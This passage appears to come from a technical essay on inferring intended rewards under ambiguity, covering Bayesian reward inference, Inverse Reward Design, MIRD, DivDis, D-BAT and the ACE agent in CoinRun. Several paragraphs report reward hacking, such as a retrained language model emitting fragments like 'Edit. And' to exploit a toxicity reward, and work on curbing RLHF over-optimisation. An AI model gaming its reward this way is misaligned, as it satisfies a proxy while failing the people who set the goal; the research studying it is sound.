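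| Probability of moving right from cell 3 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Probability of moving right from cell 4 | 84.7% | 84.7% | 20.0% |
| Probability of the whole walk | 69.7% | 69.7% | 3.5% |
| Posterior after one walk | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.5% |
| Posterior after two such walks | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

With more walks, the probability of "left end" approaches zero, while "coin" and "right end" approach one half each. Each walk multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of their likelihoods, which is always exactly 1 for "coin" and "right end". An observer who started with odds of nine to one in favour of "right end" would therefore still have those odds after a million walks. Seeing the rewards instead of the moves would not change this, because both candidates predict the rewards equally well.

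The posterior at least shows that the candidates are tied, which a trained network does not. It also changes quickly when a situation distinguishes them. If the expert walks left to a coin in cell 1 just once, the probability of "coin" rises from one half to 95%.

### Sampling instead of listing

A table can hold three candidates, but there are infinitely many if each state can have any reward. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from the posterior with a procedure called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random list of rewards, one per state, and computes the best policy for it. At each step it proposes a small change to one reward. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior, and accepts any other with probability equal to the new posterior divided by the old. P(behaviour), which is hard to calculate, cancels out of this ratio. After many steps, the time spent near any list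 of rewards is roughly proportional to its posterior probability. PolicyWalk computes a new policy only when the old one is no longer the best, which saves computation.

They tested this method on randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts that were good but imperfect. The method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policies lost less reward. They also show that Ng and Russell's answer is a special case. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, that answer is the most probable reward under a particular prior that makes most rewards likely to be near zero. This prior expresses the designer's preference for some rewards over others.

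No single reward represents a posterior with several peaks well, and the most probable reward may be a poor summary of it. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean and prove that the best policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss. With the coin in cell 1 and the two goals tied, the mean reward gives 0.5 for reaching the coin and 0.5 for reaching the right end. The best policy then visits both, collecting 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.67. This is sensible in the corridor. If the level ended at the first goal, however, the agent would have to pick one, and the mean reward would not show that the candidates disagree.

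### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, whereas an ordinary agent takes it literally. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which her reward function doesn't score sensibly because she never thought of it.

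The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights in the written reward and w the weights in the intended one, and let φ̃ count the features that an agent meets in training when it follows w̃. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where β says how good the designer is at writing rewards. Suppose the written reward leads the agent across six cells of dirt and two of grass. The intended value of that route is 6 × w(dirt) + 2 × w(grass) + 0 × w(lava), so the weight on lava drops out. It drops out for every other reward Alice could have written too, because no route on her maps has any lava. The posterior for lava is therefore the same as the prior, and a reward that penalises lava heavily is as well supported as one that ignores it.

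Rescaling these likelihoods takes a lot of computation, because the observer must solve a new planning problem for every other reward Alice might have written to find out how well she would have done with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of alternatives or use a shortcut. In the shortcut, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour.

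Their test used small grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version, similar to the coin problem, gave it two sensors that agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. Alice's reward came either from a regression on those numbers or from a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target.

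The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. Robots using the inferred posterior touched lava substantially less often than robots that took the written reward literally, and they reliably avoided it when they had clear terrain features. The classifier version was much harder for all methods because the classifier had often labelled a lava cell as something harmless before the inference began.

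The robots in the experiment were cautious because they scored each cell by the worst of the sampled rewards, not because of the posterior alone. If the weight on lava is as likely to be positive as negative, its mean is zero, and a robot that maximises the mean reward will drive straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell's team chose the worst-case rule after comparing several rules on the two simpler versions, so the results on those versions may somewhat overstate how well it works. It also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

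### When sources disagree

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. It treats these rewards as independent evidence about one intended reward, so the observer multiplies their likelihoods. This works if the model of how designers write rewards is about right.

Multiplying likelihoods can give absurd results if the model is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a person who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Suppose her statement has a likelihood of 0.98 if she wants toast, 0.0001 if she wants cake and 0.02 if she wants pasta, and her past choices have the same likelihoods with toast and cake swapped. The products are 0.000098 for both toast and cake and 0.0004 for pasta. After rescaling, pasta has a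 probability of 67%, although neither source favours it. At least one source is misleading, so it would be better to remain uncertain between toast and cake.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of multiplying likelihoods. It draws a random fraction b and simulates a set of runs, with a fraction b coming from an agent following one source's reward and the rest from an agent following the other's. It then infers a single reward that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with new values of b gives a distribution over rewards. Every reward in the distribution leads to average behaviour between the two sources' behaviours. Under the true reward, following any of them is never worse than following the worse of the two sources, but MIRD will keep a mistake that both sources recommend.

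A variant called MIRD-IF allows for errors in individual features by also simulating agents whose rewards take some weights from one source and some from the other. This matters in a small cooking game where an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and can't undo any step. One source gives a reward of 3 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta. The other gives 0 for cake, 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. Neither would lead an agent to make pasta. But if each source is wrong only about the dish it scores highest, the true reward is 0 for cake and toast and 1 for pasta, so the agent should make pasta.

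Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the resulting distributions to a planner that avoids losing its ability to satisfy a candidate reward later. The planner kept the flour when the distribution came from a method that includes the pasta reward. With methods that rely on what both sources imply, it made dough, which is useful for cake or toast but rules out pasta. Each choice is correct under the method's assumption about how the sources went wrong. A broader distribution is more likely to contain the true reward, but it gives the agent less reason to do anything. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the agent has to act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when including the true reward matters more.

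Sometimes the true reward lies between those implied by the two sources. In another of their examples, Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books cheap ones, and the choices are 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9. Her request implies the 1-hour flight, and her past bookings imply the $1 flight. The $2 flight is best under a reward that weights an hour and a dollar equally, but an assistant that considered only the two sources would not know to ask about that flight.

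### Posteriors for language models

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian reward inference to language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' output. Each data point was a pair of continuations of the same prompt, each about 20 tokens long, one from the trained model and one from the original. They assume that the trained model's text tends to have the higher reward, with the same kind of noise as in human comparisons.

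The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features from the model's internal representation of the text. Each weight starts with a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so the method fits an approximation in which each weight has its own mean and width. It does this in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's text in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and 77.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 50%. On a separate helpfulness task, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. The spread of the posterior can apparently also identify text on which the reward is untrustworthy. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the spread identified the affected outputs with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55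 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They then used the mean inferred reward to train the original model again. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words by saying little. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did and left the text fluent. This is evidence that the method can recover a usable reward. But the true reward was known throughout and fairly simple, and they acknowledge that they used small to mid-sized models and a classifier in place of human judgement.

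The claim that the procedure resolves ambiguity is less convincing. Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the total spread of the approximate posterior, on a logarithmic scale. This measure fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five, but accuracy on pairs also fell slightly, from 76.0% to 75.2%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in five parts, so if both runs used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation.

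The approximation can also hide the kind of ambiguity in the coin example. Suppose two features always rise and fall together in the data, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data measure the sum with a variance of 1/99. The exact posterior variance of the difference between the weights is 2, the same as in the prior. An approximation with a separate width for each weight gives 0.02. This makes each weight look almost exactly known, although the data contain no information about how the sum is divided between them. A falling spread is therefore weak evidence that an auditor has separated the intended reward from a proxy.

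Other posteriors over language-model rewards are meant to limit over-optimisation, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. Yang and colleagues (2024) used Bayesian reward models for this purpose. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe each response by non-negative factors and use a prior that favours having only a few of them active. They report less over-optimisation and better performance on unfamiliar data. They hope this prior will remove misleading factors such as length. But if length and quality rose together in every comparison, the prior could favour dropping one of them without indicating which.

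### Does somebody have to list the candidates?

Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *$100/$50 rewards for good references*, dismissed the Bayesian approach of listing rewards and updating on the data as trivially easy. The corridor example shows why. "Coin" received a probability of one half only because someone had put it in the table. If the only candidates had been "right end" and "left end", "right end" would have reached 95% after one walk and 99.7% after two, and we would have seemed to have found the reward with high confidence.

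A reward with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior probability of zero, whatever the data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this limit. If their robot described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wanted, so the intended reward would have a prior probability of zero. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the intended reward come from a different set than the written rewards, but still needs a prior over that set. Language models can now propose candidates, but the work of listing them is still necessary.

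If the prior is over the weights of a neural network, nobody needs to list the candidate rewards. Each setting of the weights is a reward function, and a large enough network has settings that reward the coin and others that reward the right end. Armstrong's objection therefore fails as a general argument against Bayesian methods. One commenter on his post proposed training networks to predict the reward from a whole episode and sampling their weights from the posterior. Another, Oliver Daniels, pointed to existing ensembles of reward models and thought it unclear whether one would be diverse enough to learn both goals.

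His doubt seems justified. The posterior odds between the two goals still equal their prior odds, which now depend on what share of the possible weight settings produces each goal. If a thousand times as much of the prior produced "right end" as "coin", a hundred independent samples would have less than a 10% chance of including a "coin", and a 95% chance would require about 3,000. Real samplers move through the weights in small steps, so their samples are not independent, and a sampler can stay near one solution for a long time. The ten networks that all relied on the handwritten digit came from ordinary training, not posterior sampling, but they suggest how lopsided these odds can be.

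A prior that treats the two goals equally may still not yield them separately. Suppose the reward is w₁ for reaching the coin plus w₂ for reaching the right end, with a standard normal prior on each weight. If both always happen together in training, for a total reward of 1, the data constrain the weights only to satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1. "Coin" (1, 0) and "right end" (0, 1) satisfy this, as do all the blends in between. In 48% of posterior samples, one of the weights is negative, so the agent would seek one goal and avoid the other. A person reading the samples would have to recognise that two simple goals lie behind them.

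Probability is also a poor guide to which candidates deserve attention. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong argues that for the agent trained on videos of happy people, the reward for producing more videos will always explain the data best, because it fits them perfectly. The reward for making real people happy would rank lower, but he expects a system with a good model of the world to find it without much trouble, since it explains the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He believes this strongly but says he has not proved it. If he is right, a small sample from the posterior could easily miss the most important candidate.

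In the interview, Armstrong also gives a reason why no prior may be able to determine in advance which candidates will be useful. He describes images with one handwritten digit above another, both 0 or both 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also distinguish the classes, so he counts hundreds of features. Which ones matter depends on the images the system is given later. The top and bottom digits are useful candidates if unlabelled images show a 0 above a 1, while the left and right halves are useful if the images join the left half of one digit to the right half of another.

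## Training a network to give conflicting explanations

Ten networks trained on the same data tend to rely on the same feature rather than give ten different explanations, like the networks that all used the handwritten digit and ignored the vehicle beside it. Training pushes each network towards whichever feature reduces its errors fastest. Once that feature predicts all the labels, almost no error remains from which the network could learn another.

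In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained networks separately on a toy problem with three informative inputs, and the networks all learned to use roughly the same mixture of the three. Their method, DivDis, trains several classifiers together and penalises them for giving similar answers. On the same problem, each DivDis classifier came much closer to relying on a single input.

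Classifiers that fit the same labelled images agree on those images, so the penalty has to be computed on other images. In Armstrong's example of huskies and lions, a classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the landscape would label a picture of a lion in the snow differently, and a program can detect this without knowing which label is right. DivDis therefore uses a second, unlabelled set of images in which the features occur in new combinations.

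The unlabelled images also determine what counts as a different explanation. Lee and colleagues treat two classifiers as equivalent if they give the same answer for every unlabelled image. With yes-or-no answers and four unlabelled images, there are at most 16 distinct candidates. This removes many of the trivial variants that troubled Armstrong. For example, adding a small bonus for standing still in an unvisited spot doesn't make a reward a separate candidate if the unlabelled data never show anyone standing there.

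### One network with several heads

A DivDis network has a shared body, which turns an image into a list of features, and two or more heads. Each head is a single output layer that gives its own probabilities for the labels. A training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones and passes both through the network.
2. On the labelled images, it measures how badly each head predicts the labels.
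3. On the unlabelled images, it measures how much each head's answers reveal about every other head's answers.
4. It checks whether any head answers the unlabelled images in implausible proportions, such as "yes" every time.
5. It adds up the penalties and adjusts the whole network to reduce the total.

The total is

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

CE(fᵢ) is the cross-entropy of head i on the labelled images, a standard measure of error that is low when the head gives the correct labels high probability. MI is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled images. In the last term, p(ŷᵢ) is the proportions in which head i gives each answer on the unlabelled images, and p(y) is the proportions the designer expects, which can be taken from the training labels. The KL divergence between them is zero when they match and grows as they move apart. The designer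 also chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. A training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one because the network processes two batches.

After training, somebody still has to choose a head, for instance by labelling a few of the images on which the heads disagree most.

### Why the heads should be independent

Mutual information measures how much an observer learns about one head's answer from knowing the other's. In bits, it is

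MI = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head on its own. Suppose there are four unlabelled images, and head A answers yes, yes, no, no. Head B might answer in several ways.

| Head B's answers | Relation to head A | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
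| yes, yes, no, no | Always the same | 1 bit |
| no, no, yes, yes | Always opposite | 1 bit |
| yes, no, yes, no | All four combinations, once each | 0 |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | Constant | 0 |

In the first row, both heads answer "yes" on half the images. If they were independent, this would happen on only ½ × ½ = ¼ of the images. The "yes, yes" combination therefore contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit. "No, no" contributes the same, so the total is 1 bit. The second row also totals 1 bit, from different combinations. In the third row, every combination occurs on ¼ of the images, as it would if the heads were independent, so every logarithm is zero and the total is 0 bits.

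Lee and colleagues chose to make the heads independent because penalising agreement would not ensure that they use different features. Such a penalty would make the second row the ideal, but a head that always contradicts head A can use the same feature with the answers swapped. If A goes by the digit, for example, so does its opposite. Independence also gives Armstrong's wish for independent candidates a definite meaning, relative to a set of unlabelled images.

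The constant head in the last row shows why the loss has a third term. Because this head always gives the same answer, its answers carry no information about head A's. The third term, a KL divergence, is 1 bit for this head if the designer expects "yes" half the time. The term seems useful but not essential. Removing it lowered DivDis's worst-group accuracy on one bird data set from 82.4% to 77.5%, but made little difference on some sets of faces.

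### Birds, digits and faces

The bird data set, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the fully correlated version, the labelled images show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, so the background predicts the label perfectly. The unlabelled images contain all four combinations of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the combination it handles worst, and guessing would give 50%. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds on land.

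An ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using some labelled test images to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learnt to rely on the bird. DivDis, with two heads, had 82.4%. Both methods chose between their candidates in the same way, so the gain must come from DivDis having a better candidate to choose.

Lee and colleagues also used the images that join a digit to a vehicle. When the test labels followed the vehicle, earlier methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis classified more than 75% of the images correctly. A visualisation of the pixels that affected each head's answer showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. DivDis also worked on text, including a task in which a classifier had to detect whether one sentence contradicted another, and words such as "never" were enough to predict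 the answer in training. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5% on this task, compared with 22.8% for ordinary training and 33.3% for guessing.

The results on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, are weaker. In the standard version, where a misleading feature predicts most labels but not all, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of only 55.0%. An older method called JTT reached 81.1% when tuned on examples labelled by group and 40.6% when not, so DivDis's advantage is that it needs less information. In four fully correlated versions of CelebA, DivDis scored between 67.1% and 85.6%. It scored lowest on recognising wavy hair when high cheekbones predicted it in training, a task on which ordinary training reached 71.9%. Perhaps wavy hair was already the easier feature to learn, in which case making the heads disagree would have helped little.

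DivDis helped less in a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a tube inserted to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead. For patients without a tube, who are the ones who need a diagnosis, DivDis scored 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ordinary training and 0.5 for chance. The artificial data sets probably exaggerate what the method can do, because their designers built them from two clean features.

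### Other ways to make classifiers differ

Damien Teney and colleagues proposed in 2021 to compare classifiers by their gradients. A gradient describes how much a classifier's output would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. For example, if the inputs are one number for the digit and one for the vehicle, a classifier that uses only the digit has the gradient (1, 0), and one that uses only the vehicle has (0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0 for this pair, but 1 for two classifiers that both use only the digit. Penalizing this sum during training pushes the gradients in different directions.

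Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, point out that this penalty applies at the training images, so the method needs no unlabelled ones. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) This helps anyone who can't obtain images with the features in new combinations. However, Lee and colleagues got only 33.4% on fully correlated Waterbirds with their version of Teney's method, no better than an ordinary ensemble. It also failed when the models shared most of their weights, and it found only the easiest feature when images had twice the resolution. Lee and colleagues, who ran these tests, developed a rival method, but they acknowledge that Teney's did better than theirs on one task when it had up to 96 models.

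Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, had a different objection. Teney's team compared gradients with respect to features from a fixed network that had already processed the image. If simplicity bias had made that network discard a feature, no classifier built on top of it could recover the feature. Their own method, D-BAT, trains complete models one after another. The first model trains in the ordinary way. The second has to fit the labelled images and disagree with the first on unlabelled ones, and for yes-or-no answers its penalty on each unlabelled image is

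−log (p₁(yes) p₂(no) + p₁(no) p₂(yes)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities given by the two models. If the first model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the second pays 1.71 for doing the same, 0.69 for giving 50%, and 0.20 for giving 10%. D-BAT therefore favours exactly the opposition that DivDis avoids. What keeps the second model from simply reversing the first is the labelled data, which it still has to fit.

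D-BAT provably works in a simple case where colour and shape predict every training label equally well, the first model uses only colour, and colour and shape conflict in every unlabelled example. The second model then has to use only shape. In an experiment where each digit had its own colour in training, ordinary training got 12.3% of randomly coloured digits right, and D-BAT got 90.2%. The gain was much smaller on standard Waterbirds, from 86.0% to 88.7%, and on photographs of household objects it was too small to distinguish from noise.

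Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both models at once was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complicated classifiers, missing the simplest one. That would be a problem for learning reward functions, because the simplest candidate might be correct.

### How many heads

In a toy problem with two inputs, 20 DivDis heads spread over the whole range of straight lines that could separate the labelled points, as one would hope. Lee and colleagues also tried a harder problem, using images made from four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They tested how well the best head could use each picture alone.

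| Picture | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Colour photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Going from two heads to four helped most with the house number. But even with four heads for four features, no head did much better than guessing on the photograph, the hardest feature. If the intended reward depended on a feature like that, DivDis would probably miss it, and the heads' accuracy on the labelled data would not reveal the failure.

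Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads. On fully correlated Waterbirds, with a pretrained network that was not the best choice for the task, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. It got worse with as many as 64. D-BAT stayed at 57.1% as they added models, up to five.

They also prove that having many different candidates does not guarantee a good one. Return to the four unlabelled images, and suppose that the correct answers are yes, yes, no, no. Seven heads could answer:

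- yes, yes, yes, yes
- no, no, no, no
- no, no, yes, yes
- yes, no, yes, no
- no, yes, no, yes
- yes, no, no, yes
- no, yes, yes, no

Any two of these heads agree on at most half the images, which is as much diversity as one could reasonably ask for, yet none is right on more than two of the four images. In general, there can be 2n − 1 such heads for n images, at least for suitable n. A flexible enough network can fit the labelled data with all of these heads, since the labels don't constrain its answers on unlabelled images.

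DivDis and D-BAT often succeed with two candidates anyway, so something other than the diversity penalty must be leading them to sensible ones. In the experiments, this was the network's preference for some features over others. Diversification counteracts simplicity bias but also depends on it, because without any bias the second head would be no more likely to pick out the vehicle than to pick out an arbitrary pattern.

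### How hard to push them apart

If the weight on disagreement is too low, the heads give nearly the same answers on the unlabelled images, which is easy to see. If it is too high, a head starts to get labelled images wrong, which the designer can detect by testing on labelled images kept out of training. On Waterbirds, the DivDis settings with the highest accuracy on such held-out images also gave close to the best accuracy on the worst group in the test, so the designer may not need labels for unusual combinations to choose the weights.

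The right weight varies widely. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to 0.000001. They found that the weight had to be smaller for larger networks and for unlabelled images that resembled the training images. If the first model is already right about the unlabelled images, a large weight on disagreement makes the second model wrong.

A more worrying failure does not reduce accuracy on the labelled data. A large network may learn to recognise which of the two sets an image comes from. It can then use the same easy feature on both sets and reverse its answers on the unlabelled one. The heads disagree as intended, but they have found no new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails in this way whenever telling the two sets apart is easier than learning to use a different feature.

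DivDis has a version of the same problem. Its published code calculates mutual information from the heads' average probabilities, not from their final answers. A head that gives "yes" and "no" 50% each on every unlabelled image is therefore independent of all other heads, and its average answer is balanced, so it could score zero on both penalties. This is harder if many of the unlabelled images look just like labelled ones, on which the head has to be confident. A designer can watch for the problem by checking the heads' confidence on unlabelled images and by training a small classifier to tell labelled and unlabelled images apart. If that classifier does well, disagreement between the heads is weak evidence that they use different features.

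### Which unlabelled images

The choice of unlabelled images matters at least as much as the weight. Suppose one head has learnt the digit and another the vehicle, as the designer wants. The two penalties for this pair depend on how often the digit and the vehicle match in the unlabelled images, meaning that they appear in a combination seen in training. The table assumes that both digits are equally common.

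| Images in which digit and vehicle match | Images on which the heads disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

D-BAT favours total disagreement, so it should find this pair most easily when the two features never match. DivDis favours zero mutual information, so it should do best when the features match half the time. DivDis gives the correct pair the maximum penalty when the features never match, because each head is then the exact opposite of the other.

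Benoit and colleagues proved this for a toy problem with linear classifiers and found the same pattern on the images of digits and vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the proportion of matches moved away from the one that suited each method best, and adjusting the weight or adding heads did not make up for the loss. The effect was milder on the more realistic CelebA photographs, where a sequential version of DivDis averaged 84.8% accuracy with no matches, 86.1% with half and 73.2% when everything matched. Complete matching leaves both methods without any examples on which the explanations conflict.

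The Waterbirds result of 82.4% used unlabelled images in which each kind of bird appeared on both backgrounds about equally often, and for the X-rays Lee and colleagues chose equal numbers with and without a tube. Both sets of images are ideal for DivDis. Images collected in ordinary use might be more like the fourth row, with the old combination in 90% of cases. A second head would then have to disagree with the digit head on half the images to be independent of it. The vehicle and the digit indicate different labels in only a tenth of the images, so the second head's predictions would have to differ from the label indicated by the vehicle on at least 40%. Heads that disagree about images much like those in the training set would be a warning sign of this problem.

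D-BAT also does worse when its unlabelled images come from the wrong source. It was right on 73.3% of the test when the unlabelled images joined digits to vehicles in new combinations, but on 58.0% when they joined digits to pictures of frogs, cats and other things besides cars and trucks. Ordinary training was right on 50.0%. The drop was smaller in detecting tumours on microscope slides, where D-BAT scored 93.1% with unlabelled slides from the test hospital and 88.8% with slides from another hospital. Ordinary training scored 80.3%.

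### What the network already knows

DivDis and D-BAT usually start from a network that has already learnt to recognise many kinds of objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Benoit and colleagues tested how much this matters on fully correlated Waterbirds. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 81.3% with pretraining, close to the original result, but 28.9% when the same kind of network was trained from scratch. D-BAT's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.3%. When a network has never learnt to recognise birds, its heads seem to disagree in some other way.

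Benoit's team tested whether a second network, trained from a new starting point on a head's answers, would generalise in the same way as the head. The heads that failed scored about as well on this test as the true labels did. They had learned regularities that networks pick up readily but that had little to do with birds, so checking a head's answers for consistency would not have exposed the failure.

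Even among pretrained networks, the second best scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and the best network for one data set was not the best for another. Performance on ImageNet was a poor predictor of which network would work best. The right choice also depended on the unlabelled images. In one experiment with D-BAT, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a convolutional one 56.7%. When the researchers changed only the unlabelled images, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and the convolutional one rose to 77.0%. D-BAT succeeded when the feature that the first model relied on indicated the opposite of the correct label in the unlabelled images, and different architectures tend to rely on different features.

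This makes diversification less likely to replace a person who lists the candidates. Although nobody has to name "bird" or "background", someone still has to choose a network that can represent birds, and choose images in which birds appear without their usual backgrounds. It is hard to judge these choices without knowing roughly what the candidates are.

### Larger data sets

Suitable unlabelled images are especially hard to obtain for a data set like ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) uses no separate set and instead trains its models to disagree on the training images where the ensemble has high error. The pressure to disagree on each image is weighted by the image's error divided by the square of the average error in its batch. An image with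 twice the average error has a weight of 1 when the average is 2 and a weight of 4 when the average is 0.5, so the pressure grows as the ensemble becomes more reliable. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of models at a time and trains only the last two layers.

They measured diversity by counting the different answers five models gave to each image. On slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ensemble averaged 1.09 answers, and D-BAT and DivDis each averaged 1.04, so the older methods barely diversified the models. The new method averaged 5.00, but the same five models also averaged 5.00 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Each photograph has one correct label, so at least four of the five models were wrong nearly every time. Another version, tuned to detect unfamiliar kinds of objects, came closer to what a designer wants from a set of candidates. It averaged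 1.36 answers on ordinary photographs and 4.68 on photographs of plants and animals outside its categories.

The method can improve accuracy too. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the average prediction of five models was right 43.0% of the time, compared with 37.9% for a single model. But disagreement on hard training images wouldn't help with the coin problem, where a candidate that disagrees about any training level gives the wrong reward for that level.

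In *Diversify and Conquer*, Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025) also use several heads and a mutual-information penalty, but to find unlabelled images that belong to none of the known categories and give them less influence on training. Heads trained to have different biases tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on these outliers, so disagreement helps identify them. Kong, Kim and colleagues warn that the penalty can destabilise the shared body of the network, so they let it adjust only the heads. This is presumably safer, but it prevents the penalty from making the shared body learn a new feature.

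### From labels to rewards

Most of the evidence for diversification, including all the experiments above, comes from classifiers, usually of images, so it doesn't show whether the method works as well for reward functions. Reward models trained on human comparisons are the most similar to classifiers, because they also learn from a yes-or-no label, namely whether the first answer is better. Suppose the better answer was also the longer one in every labelled comparison. The unlabelled pairs would then need to include short good answers next to long bad ones, so that one head could judge by length and another by quality. The usual ensembles of reward models can't be expected to separate the two.

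Rewards in games are often rare, which weakens the penalty. If two heads predict rewards in exactly the same 1% of situations, they agree completely, but their mutual information is just 0.08 bits. If they predicted rewards in exactly the same half of situations, it would be 1 bit. The designer would have to raise the penalty's weight about twelvefold to compensate, or choose unlabelled situations in which rewards are more common.

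Different rewards, unlike different labels, may lead to the same behaviour because of potential shaping. Two heads could agree on every training reward and give independent outputs in unfamiliar levels, yet still express the same goal. Ruling this out would require comparing the policies that the rewards lead to, which takes far more computation than comparing the heads' outputs.

The penalty separates the heads only on the unlabelled data. A classifier's users can choose those data to resemble the images it will later receive. But an agent in training can seek out situations where its reward is high, and these may be ones that neither data set covers, where all the heads could be wrong in the same way.

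For CoinRun, at least, the unlabelled data are easy to describe. They are pictures of levels where the coin is not at the right end. The designers would need to supply these pictures, but not the reward the agent should get in them.

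## An agent that formed two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues used pictures of this kind to build the sort of system Armstrong had asked for. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) received rewards only from levels with the coin at the right end. After the agent had explored some levels with the coin elsewhere, ACE produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. The team calls the algorithm proprietary, and their paper describes the steps before and after it finds the two functions, but not how it finds them.

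### From fifty unrewarded levels to two rewards

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end, which gave the program examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. Each example consisted of the last two images of the game, to show movement, with a bar across the top whose shade of grey encoded the agent's action.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward information. It moved mainly to the right, and the program saved the images from the first 50 time steps.
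3. ACE compared the new images with the training examples and produced two hypotheses, R₀ ("right end") and R₁ ("coin").
4. The program presented one high-scoring image for each hypothesis, so that a person could choose the one showing the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for 100,000 more time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward.

If the program saved 50 steps from each level, it had at most 2,500 unlabelled situations. The extra training was also short, at 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million steps.

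The human's choice provides one bit of information. A second version, which the team calls prudent, skips this choice and maximises the average of R₀ and R₁. In his interview with AXRP, Armstrong described asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. He said one of the bigger challenges was having the right candidate at all, which suggests that step 3 matters most.

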